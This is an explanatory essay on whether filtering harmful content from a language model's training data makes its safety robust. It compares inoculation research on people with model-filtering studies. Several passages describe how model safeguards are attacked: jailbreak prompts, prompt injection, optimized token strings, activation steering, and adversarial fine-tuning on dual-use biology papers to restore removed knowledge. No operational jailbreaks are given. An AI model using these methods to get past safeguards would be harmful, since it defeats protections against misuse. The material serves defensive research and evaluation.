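# Does shielding a language model from harmful content make its safety behavior brittle or robust?

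## What does it mean to shield a model, and when is its safety behavior brittle?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on text people have written, such as web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and forum threads. There is too much of this text for people to review by hand, and some of it is harmful, including abuse, instructions for crimes, and technical detail that would help someone build a weapon. Developers want models that will not pass such things on. One developer deletes the harmful text before training starts, while another keeps it and adds an explanation of what is wrong with it. Developers disagree about which approach leaves a model safer when someone tries to misuse it, argue with it or retrain it.

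In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on dual-use biology (research that could serve medicine or weapons) and trained models from scratch on the remaining text. They expected that an attacker would struggle to get harmful behavior from a model that had never learned the underlying facts. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) object that clean data is not enough, because models generalize. For example, a model that has learned only that a certain drug can cause heart failure, which is a fair warning to patients, has most of an answer for someone who wants to cause heart failure. So instead of relying on deletion, Li and colleagues inserted a short label after every hundred words or so of training text, marking the passage as safe or unsafe. A related idea in psychology is the inoculation hypothesis, which says that people's beliefs withstand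 challenges better after they have encountered weakened arguments against them.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the amount of text at more than 10 trillion tokens. Nearly all of a model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. Some developers end pretraining with a shorter phase, called "annealing" or "midtraining", that uses a larger share of specialist and high-quality text. O'Brien and colleagues used 500 billion tokens for the main run and 50 billion for annealing.

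A newly pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't consistently answer questions or decline them until post-training teaches it to. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a much smaller, more selective set of examples, often requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It changes the model's responses but may leave its underlying knowledge intact.

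A developer can shield a model from harmful content, or expose the model to it, through the pretraining corpus, the annealing mix, or the fine-tuning examples. Developers can also choose when during pretraining to intervene, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies that timing. Many developers intervene in both pretraining and post-training. For instance, the safety work in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) consisted of filtering harmful content from the pretraining data and then safety-focused post-training. Other people who obtain a model may fine-tune it again on data the original developer didn't choose.

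### Three ways to treat a harmful document

Take an invented example, a forum post that heaps insults on a religious minority.

- Shielding keeps the post out of training altogether. The model learns from the rest of the forum, or from none of it.
- Raw exposure leaves the post as the crawler found it, with no comment. The model learns to predict the insults as it would any other text.
- Refuted exposure keeps the post but attaches a warning, correction, refusal or explanation, such as a paragraph on why the post's claims are false and whom they hurt.

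The usual tool for shielding is data filtering, in which a rule or a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) flags material for removal. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to score each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed every document above a threshold and pretrained new models on the rest. A lower threshold catches more weapons material but also removes more harmless chemistry and biology. Filters can also remove tokens within documents, which is the subject of *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

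Refuted exposure comes in stronger and weaker forms. A full explanation gives the model reasons, whereas Li and colleagues inserted only a one-word verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", and for unsafe passages the name of a category such as violence. Rewriting is a borderline case, since another model rephrases the harmful passage in a safer form, and the information may survive even though the original wording does not. Conditional training is weaker than the inserted verdicts because it only puts a quality tag in front of a document. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained this way still acquires the harmful knowledge, which a clever enough prompt might elicit. The objection applies to any form of refuted exposure that leaves dangerous facts in the text. It applies much less to the forum post, which contains no dangerous facts.

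Some filtering is already common. The OpenAI summary, from September 2026, lists safety filtering among the steps before training. It describes screening for illegal content that may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking of illegal content. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists filtering of pornographic and violent material.

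How much these companies remove is harder to find out. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, most pretraining removes a small amount of harmful content with simple rules, such as lists of blocked web addresses or swear words. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) complain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers' model cards often omit the amount of data filtered, which makes results hard to compare. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about it. A typical commercial model has therefore been shielded from some harmful content but exposed to a good deal of it, in proportions that outsiders cannot check.

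### Dangerous knowledge and harmful propensity

The word "safety" covers two separate concerns, dangerous knowledge and harmful propensity. Dangerous knowledge means specific facts or methods that would help someone cause serious harm, such as a laboratory method for working with a lethal virus. Harmful propensity means a tendency to behave badly that needs no special knowledge, such as a willingness to write a page of abuse about a named classmate. Any model with a command of ordinary English is able to write that page, so the only question is whether it will.

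O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from tendencies such as rudeness and eagerness to please. In their account, knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents, so a developer has some hope of finding and removing those documents. The tendencies can't be traced to a small subset in this way. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this difference explains why filtering experiments have reached conflicting results.

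A model can lack harmful knowledge without refusing harmful requests, or the reverse. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, gives the example of a model that lacks the knowledge to make a bomb and so is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. In the reverse case, a model has the method in its weights but reliably declines to share it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model, without any safeguards. Such versions let testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

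Knowledge and propensity also need different tests. Researchers measure knowledge with exams such as WMDP-Bio, a common one in biology. It has four options per question, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. Its questions cover harmless background knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. To measure propensity, researchers make harmful requests and count how often the model complies. They can infer little about a model's propensity from a low exam score, or about its knowledge from a high refusal rate.

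Some dangerous abilities fit neither category well. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, but it was still better at them than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which the company attributes to general improvement. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 found software vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in one set of tests, compared with 80% for Anthropic's stronger Mythos 5. It was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, succeeding 4 times to Mythos 5's 13. Leaving out training for a skill evidently does not guarantee that a model will lack it, at least when the skill grows out of ordinary programming. Similarly, Casper and colleagues count hacking among the open problems for data filtering because its offensive and defensive uses are closely intertwined.

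### Brittle under what pressure?

A model's safety behavior is brittle if the model loses it under a stated pressure, and robust if the model keeps it. The pressures fall into five classes.

A model should at least refuse direct requests, meaning those that openly ask for something harmful. Ordinary refusal training is enough to achieve this, and the three models that Li and colleagues compared almost never complied with such requests.

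Jailbreaks are inputs designed to make a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. A successful jailbreak stops the model from refusing without changing its weights or knowledge.

Harmful information in the prompt works differently, because it gives the model knowledge it lacks. The user, or a search tool connected to the model, provides the dangerous passage, and the model only has to read and apply it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage unaided, so the model's help may not add much in such cases.

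Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data, such as when a company adapts a model to its own documents. It can unintentionally weaken refusals. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to restore a capability or behavior that safeguards had removed or suppressed.

Li and colleagues rank direct requests as the easiest to withstand, manipulation of the input as harder, and fine-tuning as hardest. That order makes sense for a model that relies on refusals to be safe, but it may not hold for one that is safe because it lacks harmful knowledge, since fine-tuning on harmless data would not supply that knowledge.

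Which pressures matter also depends on how the developer releases the model. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, outsiders can send it prompts, but they can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that as a service. When the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, retrain it, and switch off any external filter that came with it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can only increase the amount of fine-tuning and data required. EleutherAI therefore claims "tamper-resistance" for its filtered models and avoids the stronger word "robustness".

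### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the harmful output, so a lower rate is safer. In an invented example, two models are each tested on the same 200 harmful requests three times: asked plainly, wrapped in jailbreak prompts, and asked plainly again after benign fine-tuning.

| Pressure (invented data) | Model A | Model B |
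|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 2 of 200 (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Jailbreak prompts | 8 of 200 (4%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Direct requests after benign fine-tuning | 124 of 200 (62%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |

Model A is robust to jailbreak prompts and brittle to fine-tuning, and Model B is the reverse, so a buyer learns almost nothing from hearing either one called "robust" without hearing what it is robust to. A developer who tested only direct requests would call them equally safe. A is clearly the better choice for a chat service that lets nobody fine-tune, even though B looks better when the two attacks are averaged (24%, against 33% for A). If the weights were published, A's resistance to jailbreaks would matter little, because one round of ordinary retraining removes most of its refusals.

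The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 5%, for example, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is about 54%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Developers have begun to report results in this form. Anthropic (2026) measured prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. The chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 83.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for its successor, Haiku 5.5. The 7.1% is an average over different tasks, including 0.2% for coding and 24.4% for operating a computer through its screen. For jailbreaks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a similarly strict measure, under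 which the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help on every attempt the attacker's budget allows. OpenAI also used attackers that had not helped produce the training data, since a model may do well only because it was trained on the same tricks.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a harmful output. Li and colleagues report two counts, one of all answers without a recognizable refusal and one of only the answers that another model judges to be unsafe compliance. The choice matters most for shielded models, because they may try to answer a weapons question and get the science wrong. Such an answer is harmful by the first count, even though it may be of no use to an attacker.

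O'Brien and colleagues found a contrast like the one between Models A and B when they compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. When the prompt contained a passage with the answer to a biology question, the filtered models used it to answer well, while circuit breaking largely prevented this. After benign fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology exam did not rise. Models with both defenses resisted more of the attacks, but none withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.

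## Does sheltering people from opposing arguments leave them easier to persuade?

The suspicion that shielding might backfire comes largely from experiments on people that began around 1960. McGuire's *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961) assumes that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding whatever contradicts them, a habit psychologists call selective exposure. Someone who does this for years lives in what McGuire calls an "aseptic" environment. They become very sure of the belief but are easy to talk out of it once they have to hear a good argument against it.

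McGuire compared a person sheltered from opposing arguments to one raised free of germs, who looks healthy until the first infection. Extra vitamins won't help the germ-free person much, but a vaccine will. By the same reasoning, giving people more arguments for what they already believe should do little, because they think the point is obvious and hardly pay attention. Showing them a few arguments against the belief should work better, if the arguments are too weak to convince them but strong enough to make them think about a defense. McGuire weakened the opposing arguments by stating them briefly and then refuting them at length.

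To test this he needed beliefs that people really had never heard anyone dispute. According to Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, McGuire doubted that people shelter most of their attitudes to any great extent, so he went looking for "cultural truisms", beliefs that nearly everyone in a society shares and nobody questions. He found them in health. Up to three quarters of the students he surveyed marked the very top of a 15-point scale for statements such as these:

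- It is a good idea to brush your teeth after every meal.
- Mental illness is not contagious.
- Penicillin has been, almost without exception, of great benefit to mankind.
- Everyone should get a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early.

### The first experiment

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first test in 1961. Students attended two sessions, two days apart, believing they were taking a test of analytical thinking. In the first session they worked through a defense of each truism. A supportive defense gave reasons why the truism was true, while a refutational defense mentioned arguments against it and refuted them. In the second session the students read an essay that attacked the truism with the same arguments the refutational defense had mentioned, now at full strength. They then rated their belief in the truism from 1 (definitely false) to 15 (definitely true).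 *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a thesis that reviews this line of research, gives the scores.

| Defense in the first session | Belief with no attack | Belief after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Supportive | 14.3 | 7.4 |
| Refutational | 13.9 | 10.3 |

A single essay attacking the truism moved students who had been given no defense from near-certainty to slightly below the midpoint of the scale, a fall of six points. Refutation prevented about three fifths of that fall. The supportive defense prevented about an eighth, which could easily be chance. Before the attack, however, the supportive defense had produced the highest agreement with the truism, so choosing a defense by those scores would have meant choosing the less protective one. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect.

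The experiment also compared students who read a finished defense with students who had to write their own, with or without an outline. Those who read refutations scored above 11 after the attack, while those who wrote them scored a little over 9. Reading good answers evidently helped more, at least over two days, than trying to think of them. One might expect the opposite if sheltered people are vulnerable because they lack practice, but McGuire and Papageorgis had predicted this result, reasoning that people who have never defended a belief have nothing to write. Foster reports that about half of the students who wrote without an outline produced one argument or none.

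### Does refuting one argument protect against another?

These results may simply be due to students recognizing an argument they have seen refuted and remembering the reply. If so, refutation would be of little use against new arguments.

Papageorgis and McGuire therefore ran a follow-up in which some students read refutations of the arguments that an attack would use a week later, and others read refutations of different arguments against the same truism. By Vinson's account, the attack cut belief from 13.23 to 5.73 among students who had read no defense. Reading refutations of different arguments gave students some protection against arguments they had never seen. Their belief ended at 8.70, well above the undefended group and not significantly below the students who had read refutations of the attack's own arguments.

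McGuire's next experiment complicated this. He gave 168 University of Illinois students essays of about 600 words, with five minutes for each. The defense and the attack came in the same two-hour session. Belief averaged 12.44 with neither defense nor attack, and 9.94 after an attack with no defense. The scores below are for students who read a defense before the attack.

| Defense read before the attack | Attack repeats the refuted arguments | Attack uses new arguments |
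|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | (does not apply) | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation alone protected the students almost completely against the arguments it covered but gave them no protection against new ones. Adding a supportive essay, which was nearly useless alone, restored most of the protection against new arguments. McGuire interpreted this to mean that a refutation shows people their belief is open to attack, which makes them want reasons for it, and that the essay supplies those reasons immediately. Without the essay, people have to find reasons themselves, which takes time. These students had only minutes to do that, compared with a week in the follow-up.

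Because the explanation came after the result, it needed its own test, which McGuire ran in 1962. Vinson reports that refuting different arguments gave stronger protection after two days than immediately, as McGuire had predicted. The protection people got from refuting the same arguments held up for two days but had dropped significantly by the seventh. Supportive essays gave little protection, and it was gone within two days.

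### Threat and refutation

McGuire's theory thus has two parts, threat and refutation. Threat is a person's realization that someone could attack their belief, which motivates them to defend it. Refutation gives them material for the defense and an example of how to use it.

The best early evidence that threat matters comes from an experiment in which McGuire and Papageorgis warned some students that an attack was coming. According to Vinson, those students' final scores averaged 11.67, compared with 10.93 for the others. The whole gain came from students with supportive defenses. This fits the theory well, because students with refutational defenses had just read arguments against the truism and hardly needed a warning that such arguments exist. In a 1965 experiment by Anderson and McGuire, reassurance weakened supportive defenses but left refutational ones as strong as before.

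It is less clear what people do once they feel threatened. In the follow-up on same and different arguments, students also rated the credibility of the attack. Undefended students gave it about 54 out of 70, students who had read refutations of the same arguments gave it about 45, and those who had read refutations of other arguments rated it almost as low. The researchers also counted the arguments that students could produce for their own side. The groups that had read refutations produced only slightly more, and the difference could be due to chance. The early experiments are therefore fairly convincing evidence that refutation makes people discount later attacks, but much weaker evidence that it makes them build a case of their own, which is the part of the theory that the vaccine comparison depends on.

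Foster also doubted the premise that people can't think of arguments against a truism. In a pilot study, she gave psychology undergraduates five minutes to write arguments against a mix of truisms and more debatable statements. They wrote between two and three arguments per truism, with no significant difference from the debatable statements, so they evidently knew more about the opposing side than the premise suggests. But coming up with an objection is easier than answering one, and Foster did not ask them to answer any. Just writing the objections shifted some of the students' opinions, and the shift was still there a week later.

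The treatment can also have a small downside. In the Illinois experiment, students who read only a refutation, with no attack afterward, rated the truisms at 11.30, compared with 13.48 for those who read only supporting arguments. Even a weakened argument can persuade, and some readers may remember it better than the reply.

### What later researchers found

In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 cases in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*. Inoculation protected people against persuasion better than supportive messages or no treatment did. It worked as well against arguments it hadn't refuted as against those it had, which supports Papageorgis and McGuire's earlier finding that protection spreads to other arguments.

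The evidence did not support other predictions. Messages that produced more threat did not produce more resistance, and neither did topics that people cared about more. Banas and Rains also did not find the rise and later fall in resistance that McGuire's account of delay requires. Resistance was about the same immediately and after a moderate wait, and it declined after roughly two weeks. It is unclear how much this counts against threat as a mechanism, because nearly every inoculation message contains some threat simply by mentioning opposing arguments, and comparing more threat with less is a weaker test than comparing some with none. Still, the pooled evidence that inoculation works is stronger than the evidence for McGuire's explanation of why.

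The effects were also modest. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) quotes them as Cohen's *f*, which compares the spread between group averages with the spread among people within each group. By convention, .10 is small, .25 medium and .40 large. The meta-analysis put inoculation's advantage at .21 over no treatment and .11 over supportive messages, though only about half of the pooled studies included a supportive message. The meta-analysis excluded all of McGuire's own experiments because he had published too few statistics.

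That gap was one reason Fransen and colleagues, including Rains, repeated the original experiment. McGuire had deposited his essays in a public archive, so they could reuse some of his wording. They recruited students at three Dutch universities and gave them two truisms, an old one about the benefits of antibiotics and a new one about the importance of investing in education. Each student read refutations, supportive essays or nothing, then rated both beliefs. Two to seven days later, the students read an attack on each truism and rated the beliefs again. After dropouts and exclusions, 679 students remained.

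Belief fell by 2.22 points on the 15-point scale among untreated students, by 2.40 among those who had read supportive essays, and by 1.40 among those who had read refutations. The effect size for refutation was *f* = .26 compared with support and .21 compared with no treatment. Fransen and colleagues estimate the corresponding effects in the 1961 experiment at .34 and .43, so the advantage over support replicated reasonably well, while the advantage over no treatment was about half as large.

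The benefit seems smaller still in the students' final scores. After the attack, the refutation group averaged 11.51, the supportive group 10.97 and the untreated group 10.91. The refutation group's lead was about half a point, on a scale where individual students typically differed by two. Part of the difference in *change* arose because the supportive essays had raised belief before the attack and the refutations had not. Refutation clearly beat no treatment for education (*f* = .26) but not for antibiotics (*f* = .07), possibly because the antibiotics essays were sixty years old and no longer persuasive.

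The exclusions are also a problem. Fransen and colleagues followed the original procedure, first measuring belief after the treatment, and dropped the 188 students who scored below 10 on either truism. If reading the opposing arguments pushed some students below 10, dropping them from the refutation group before the attack would make refutation look safer than it is. The effect on the result is probably small, but a rating taken before the treatment would have shown whether this happened, and Fransen and colleagues recommend that future studies include one.

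### Prebunking: better judgment or more suspicion?

Most current work on inoculation concerns misinformation and is called "prebunking", which means warning people before they encounter a false claim. Some prebunking follows McGuire closely and refutes a particular claim, such as a myth about climate change. Much of it instead teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques, including emotional language, fake experts and false dilemmas. In the online game *Bad News*, players run a fake news outlet and use these techniques themselves. Teaching techniques is much more practical than refuting every falsehood, because the lessons can apply to topics their designers never thought of.

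Fransen and colleagues argue that teaching people about manipulation techniques is also a different treatment from McGuire's. His refutations always concerned the belief he wanted to protect, and they were supposed to strengthen it. Lessons about technique teach people to judge messages, and the usual test is whether people rate misleading posts as less reliable. A person can notice that a post is manipulative and still half believe it.

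Then there is the question of what happens to true messages. Suppose a reader sorts true and false headlines before and after some training.

| Reader (invented data) | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| After training that sharpens judgment | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 80% | 42% | 1.04 |

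The last column gives *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory of how well a reader can tell false headlines from true ones, separate from how readily they call headlines false. The formula is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of false headlines that the reader calls false, *F* is the share of true headlines that the reader calls false, and *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Both kinds of training improve the reader's score on false headlines by ten points, but only one improves the reader's judgment. The other just makes the reader call more headlines false, which researchers would miss if they tested only false headlines.

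In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023), Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed earlier experiments with *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about the pandemic. They argued that players became more likely to call any headline false, whether or not it was, and did not get better at telling true headlines from false ones.

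The most thorough reply is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025), in which Almog Simchon and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants. They found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general. Sander van der Linden, who helped design *Bad News*, is a co-author, so the paper isn't a neutral assessment. But it applies the critics' own method to far more experiments than the 2023 reanalysis did, so on present evidence it should carry more weight. The suspicion effect is best seen as a risk of particular designs, which researchers can detect by including enough true items in the test.

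The same worry applies to McGuire's results. His students became more skeptical of arguments they had never seen refuted. He had written the attacks in his experiments as propaganda, so skepticism was always the right response to them. He did not test whether inoculated students would also resist a good argument against a wrong belief.

### How long it lasts, and for which beliefs

Protection against misinformation fades over time. *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance Against Misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Written and video treatments could still work after a month, while the effect of games wore off faster. Booster sessions that refreshed people's memory of the treatment extended its effect. Lasting protection seems to depend mostly on people remembering what they learned, whereas McGuire expected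 them to keep strengthening their own defenses once something had alarmed them.

McGuire warned that his findings might not hold for controversial subjects. People who already know that others disagree with them have a reason to take supporting arguments seriously, so he expected supportive defenses to work better there and refutation to lose some of its advantage. Later studies partly support his view. Szybillo and Heslin (1973), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, tested the defenses on a controversial marketing issue and found that all of them gave some protection, though refutation still worked better than direct support. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, found an inoculating effect on a disputed belief when group members had to defend it in discussion. Isaacs and Atkins (1972), in *Effect of Using Truisms of Different Involvement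 Levels on Results Predicted*, found that even among truisms, McGuire's predictions held only for one in which people had little personal stake.

The most awkward result for the theory comes from a study by Pryor and Steinfatt, which Vinson describes. They repeated McGuire's procedure with beliefs that students held strongly, moderately or hardly at all. The strong beliefs should have behaved like McGuire's truisms, but supportive essays and both kinds of refutation all protected them completely. Pryor suggested that these beliefs were no longer truisms because students had by then heard arguments on both sides. Vinson's own figures are consistent with this. Only a quarter of the ratings in his 1978 sample were at the top of the scale, compared with up to three quarters in McGuire's time. When Fransen and colleagues piloted the original truisms with Dutch students, average scores ranged from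 6.25 to 11.73. If Pryor was right, students who had already heard both sides could, unlike McGuire's students, make good use of a supportive essay alone.

That is a comparison between decades, though, and much else changed in between. None of these experimenters sheltered anyone. They compared ways of treating beliefs that they assumed were already sheltered, so they learned much more about the treatments than about the sheltering. There is good evidence that people who read an opposing argument together with its refutation later resist that argument better than people who read nothing. The effect is small to medium and lasts for weeks rather than years. Reading the opposing argument alone clearly weakens the belief, since the attacks in these experiments were opposing arguments presented alone. It is still only an inference that years of shelter made the students so easy to persuade. A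 direct test would require raising two groups of people who differ only in the arguments they have met. Nobody can do this with students, but developers can approximate it by varying a language model's training data.

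## Does a model that never learned dangerous facts stay ignorant under attack?

McGuire's students were easy to persuade because they had no defense for a belief they held. A model that has never learned how to make a weapon has no such belief for an attacker to overturn. This is the strongest argument for shielding. Refusal training leaves dangerous facts in the weights, so the developer has to anticipate every prompt that could get past the refusals, and an attacker needs only one. If the facts are missing, the same prompt gets the model to comply, but the model can't provide anything useful.

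When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the results of *Deep Ignorance*, Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers, said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is much bolder than saying a model can't reveal what it doesn't know. An attacker who has the weights can supply new knowledge, in the prompt or by fine-tuning, instead of trying to extract old knowledge. So it matters both how ignorant filtering leaves a model and how much work it takes to teach the model what it missed.

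### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues' filter had two stages. For the first, they gave about 15,000 scientific papers on dual-use biology to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and had it pick out technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. After a second check of each term, the list had 6,178 entries. Some are plainly relevant, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola. Others, such as "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", are common in ordinary medical writing. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of the terms.

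In tests, this keyword list caught 98% of the dual-use documents, but around half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A classifier then checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Its threshold was still strict: it rejected a document if any part had more than about a 1% estimated probability of being dual-use.

O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of the filter. The strong version used only the keyword list and removed 8.42% of documents from the main run and 9.36% from the annealing phase. The weak version filtered the main run the same way but added the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96%. These are large shares for such a narrow topic, and the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little.

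They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) from scratch. They replaced the removed documents with other text, so every model trained on the same number of tokens, 550 billion. One run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The main burden is having to train a new model, because a developer can't apply this kind of filter to one that already exists.

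### How much did the filtered models know?

The WMDP-Bio exam is a poor measure of knowledge because a model can answer many of its questions through test-taking skill, which a biology filter doesn't remove. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the answer options without the questions, and each model got at least half right. They dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly and kept the remaining 868 of the original 1,273.

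The researchers also gave the exam in a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees the four options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer after the question, adjusted for the answer's length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. This makes it much harder to succeed by comparing options.

| Model | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions | Cloze format |
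|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Strong filter | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |

In the cloze format, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, even with the guessable questions removed. Some of that remaining lead probably still comes from guesswork, and some may come from general biology knowledge that helps rule out wrong options.

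O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had less practice with exams. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 more documents of multiple-choice questions. Both scores rose by about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model did know less. Filtering hardly changed general ability. The average over four general tests was 56.1% for the unfiltered model, 57.9% with the weak filter and 55.5% with the strong one.

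The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full exam, and its cloze score was 11 points above chance. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a modestly capable model, but not whether the same filter would keep a far more capable model ignorant.

Anthropic's experiment on weapons knowledge, published in the same month, had a smaller effect. At the threshold that Chen and colleagues preferred, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They reported this as a 33% reduction, using the formula

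share of knowledge removed = (*U* − *F*) / (*U* − 25%),

where *U* is the unfiltered model's accuracy, *F* is the filtered model's, and 25% is chance. Here that is 2.9 points out of 8.7. The same formula gives about a half for O'Brien and colleagues' 868 questions, and all or nearly all for their cloze test. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code at that threshold, though their results for mathematics were noisy.

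Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier can fail as a filter. Of the six methods they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions sorted test documents most accurately. But when they added it as a second check on flagged documents, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that the test documents, which were synthetic, differed too much from real web pages. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge and left that to future work.

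### Prompts, fine-tuning and borrowed knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with two kinds of prompt. One began with 16 solved biology questions, to encourage correct answers. The other began with a string of tokens that a search program had optimized for the same purpose. Under both attacks, the filtered models revealed less dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered model. They resisted the optimized string better than circuit breaking, the post-training defense that served as the main comparison, but resisted the solved questions less well. The argument for shielding predicts resistance to such prompts, since neither contains the missing facts.

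A third attack, which directly altered the models' internal activations, raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but did not work in the cloze format. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models tricks for multiple-choice exams, which is plausible because the exam allows many of them.

Fine-tuning is the harder test because it can teach the model new facts. The filtered models had learned no biology from fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, but for the adversarial version O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 papers on dual-use biology. They trained on the papers twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The collection included papers that the exam's writers had used to write the questions, so it was close to ideal training material for the exam.

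The filtered models did learn from the papers, but slowly. Their performance improved but was still well below the unfiltered model's, according to a summary from the time of the paper in O'Brien's running notes on LessWrong (2026). This was a much better result than any post-training defense had achieved. But it doesn't support Casper's statement that the model had "no basis" for acquiring the capability, because such a model would not have improved at all.

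Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the missing facts, and no defense worked when the attacker also fine-tuned the model. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. An expert would know the answers, a layperson would struggle, and anyone who had the abstract would find the questions trivial.

This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use biology for trusted researchers and give everyone else the model without the database. If the weights are published, nobody can control what goes into the prompt.

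### Removing words instead of documents

If a long article contains one dangerous paragraph, a filter that works on whole documents has to either discard the article or keep the paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed only the relevant tokens. Radford had already seen a model learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model he helped train in 2019, picked up some basic French from a few stray French sentences in its English training documents.

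Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for weapons because their models were too small to learn much about weapons. They tried to remove medical knowledge without damaging knowledge of biology. A small classifier labeled each token as medical or not based on the words on both sides, since "virus" could refer to medicine or computer security. They then tried loss masking, which leaves medical tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them, and removal, which also replaces each of those tokens with a placeholder.

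When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering harmed biology knowledge less than document filtering did. The effect of filtering, relative to an unfiltered model, also grew with model size. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

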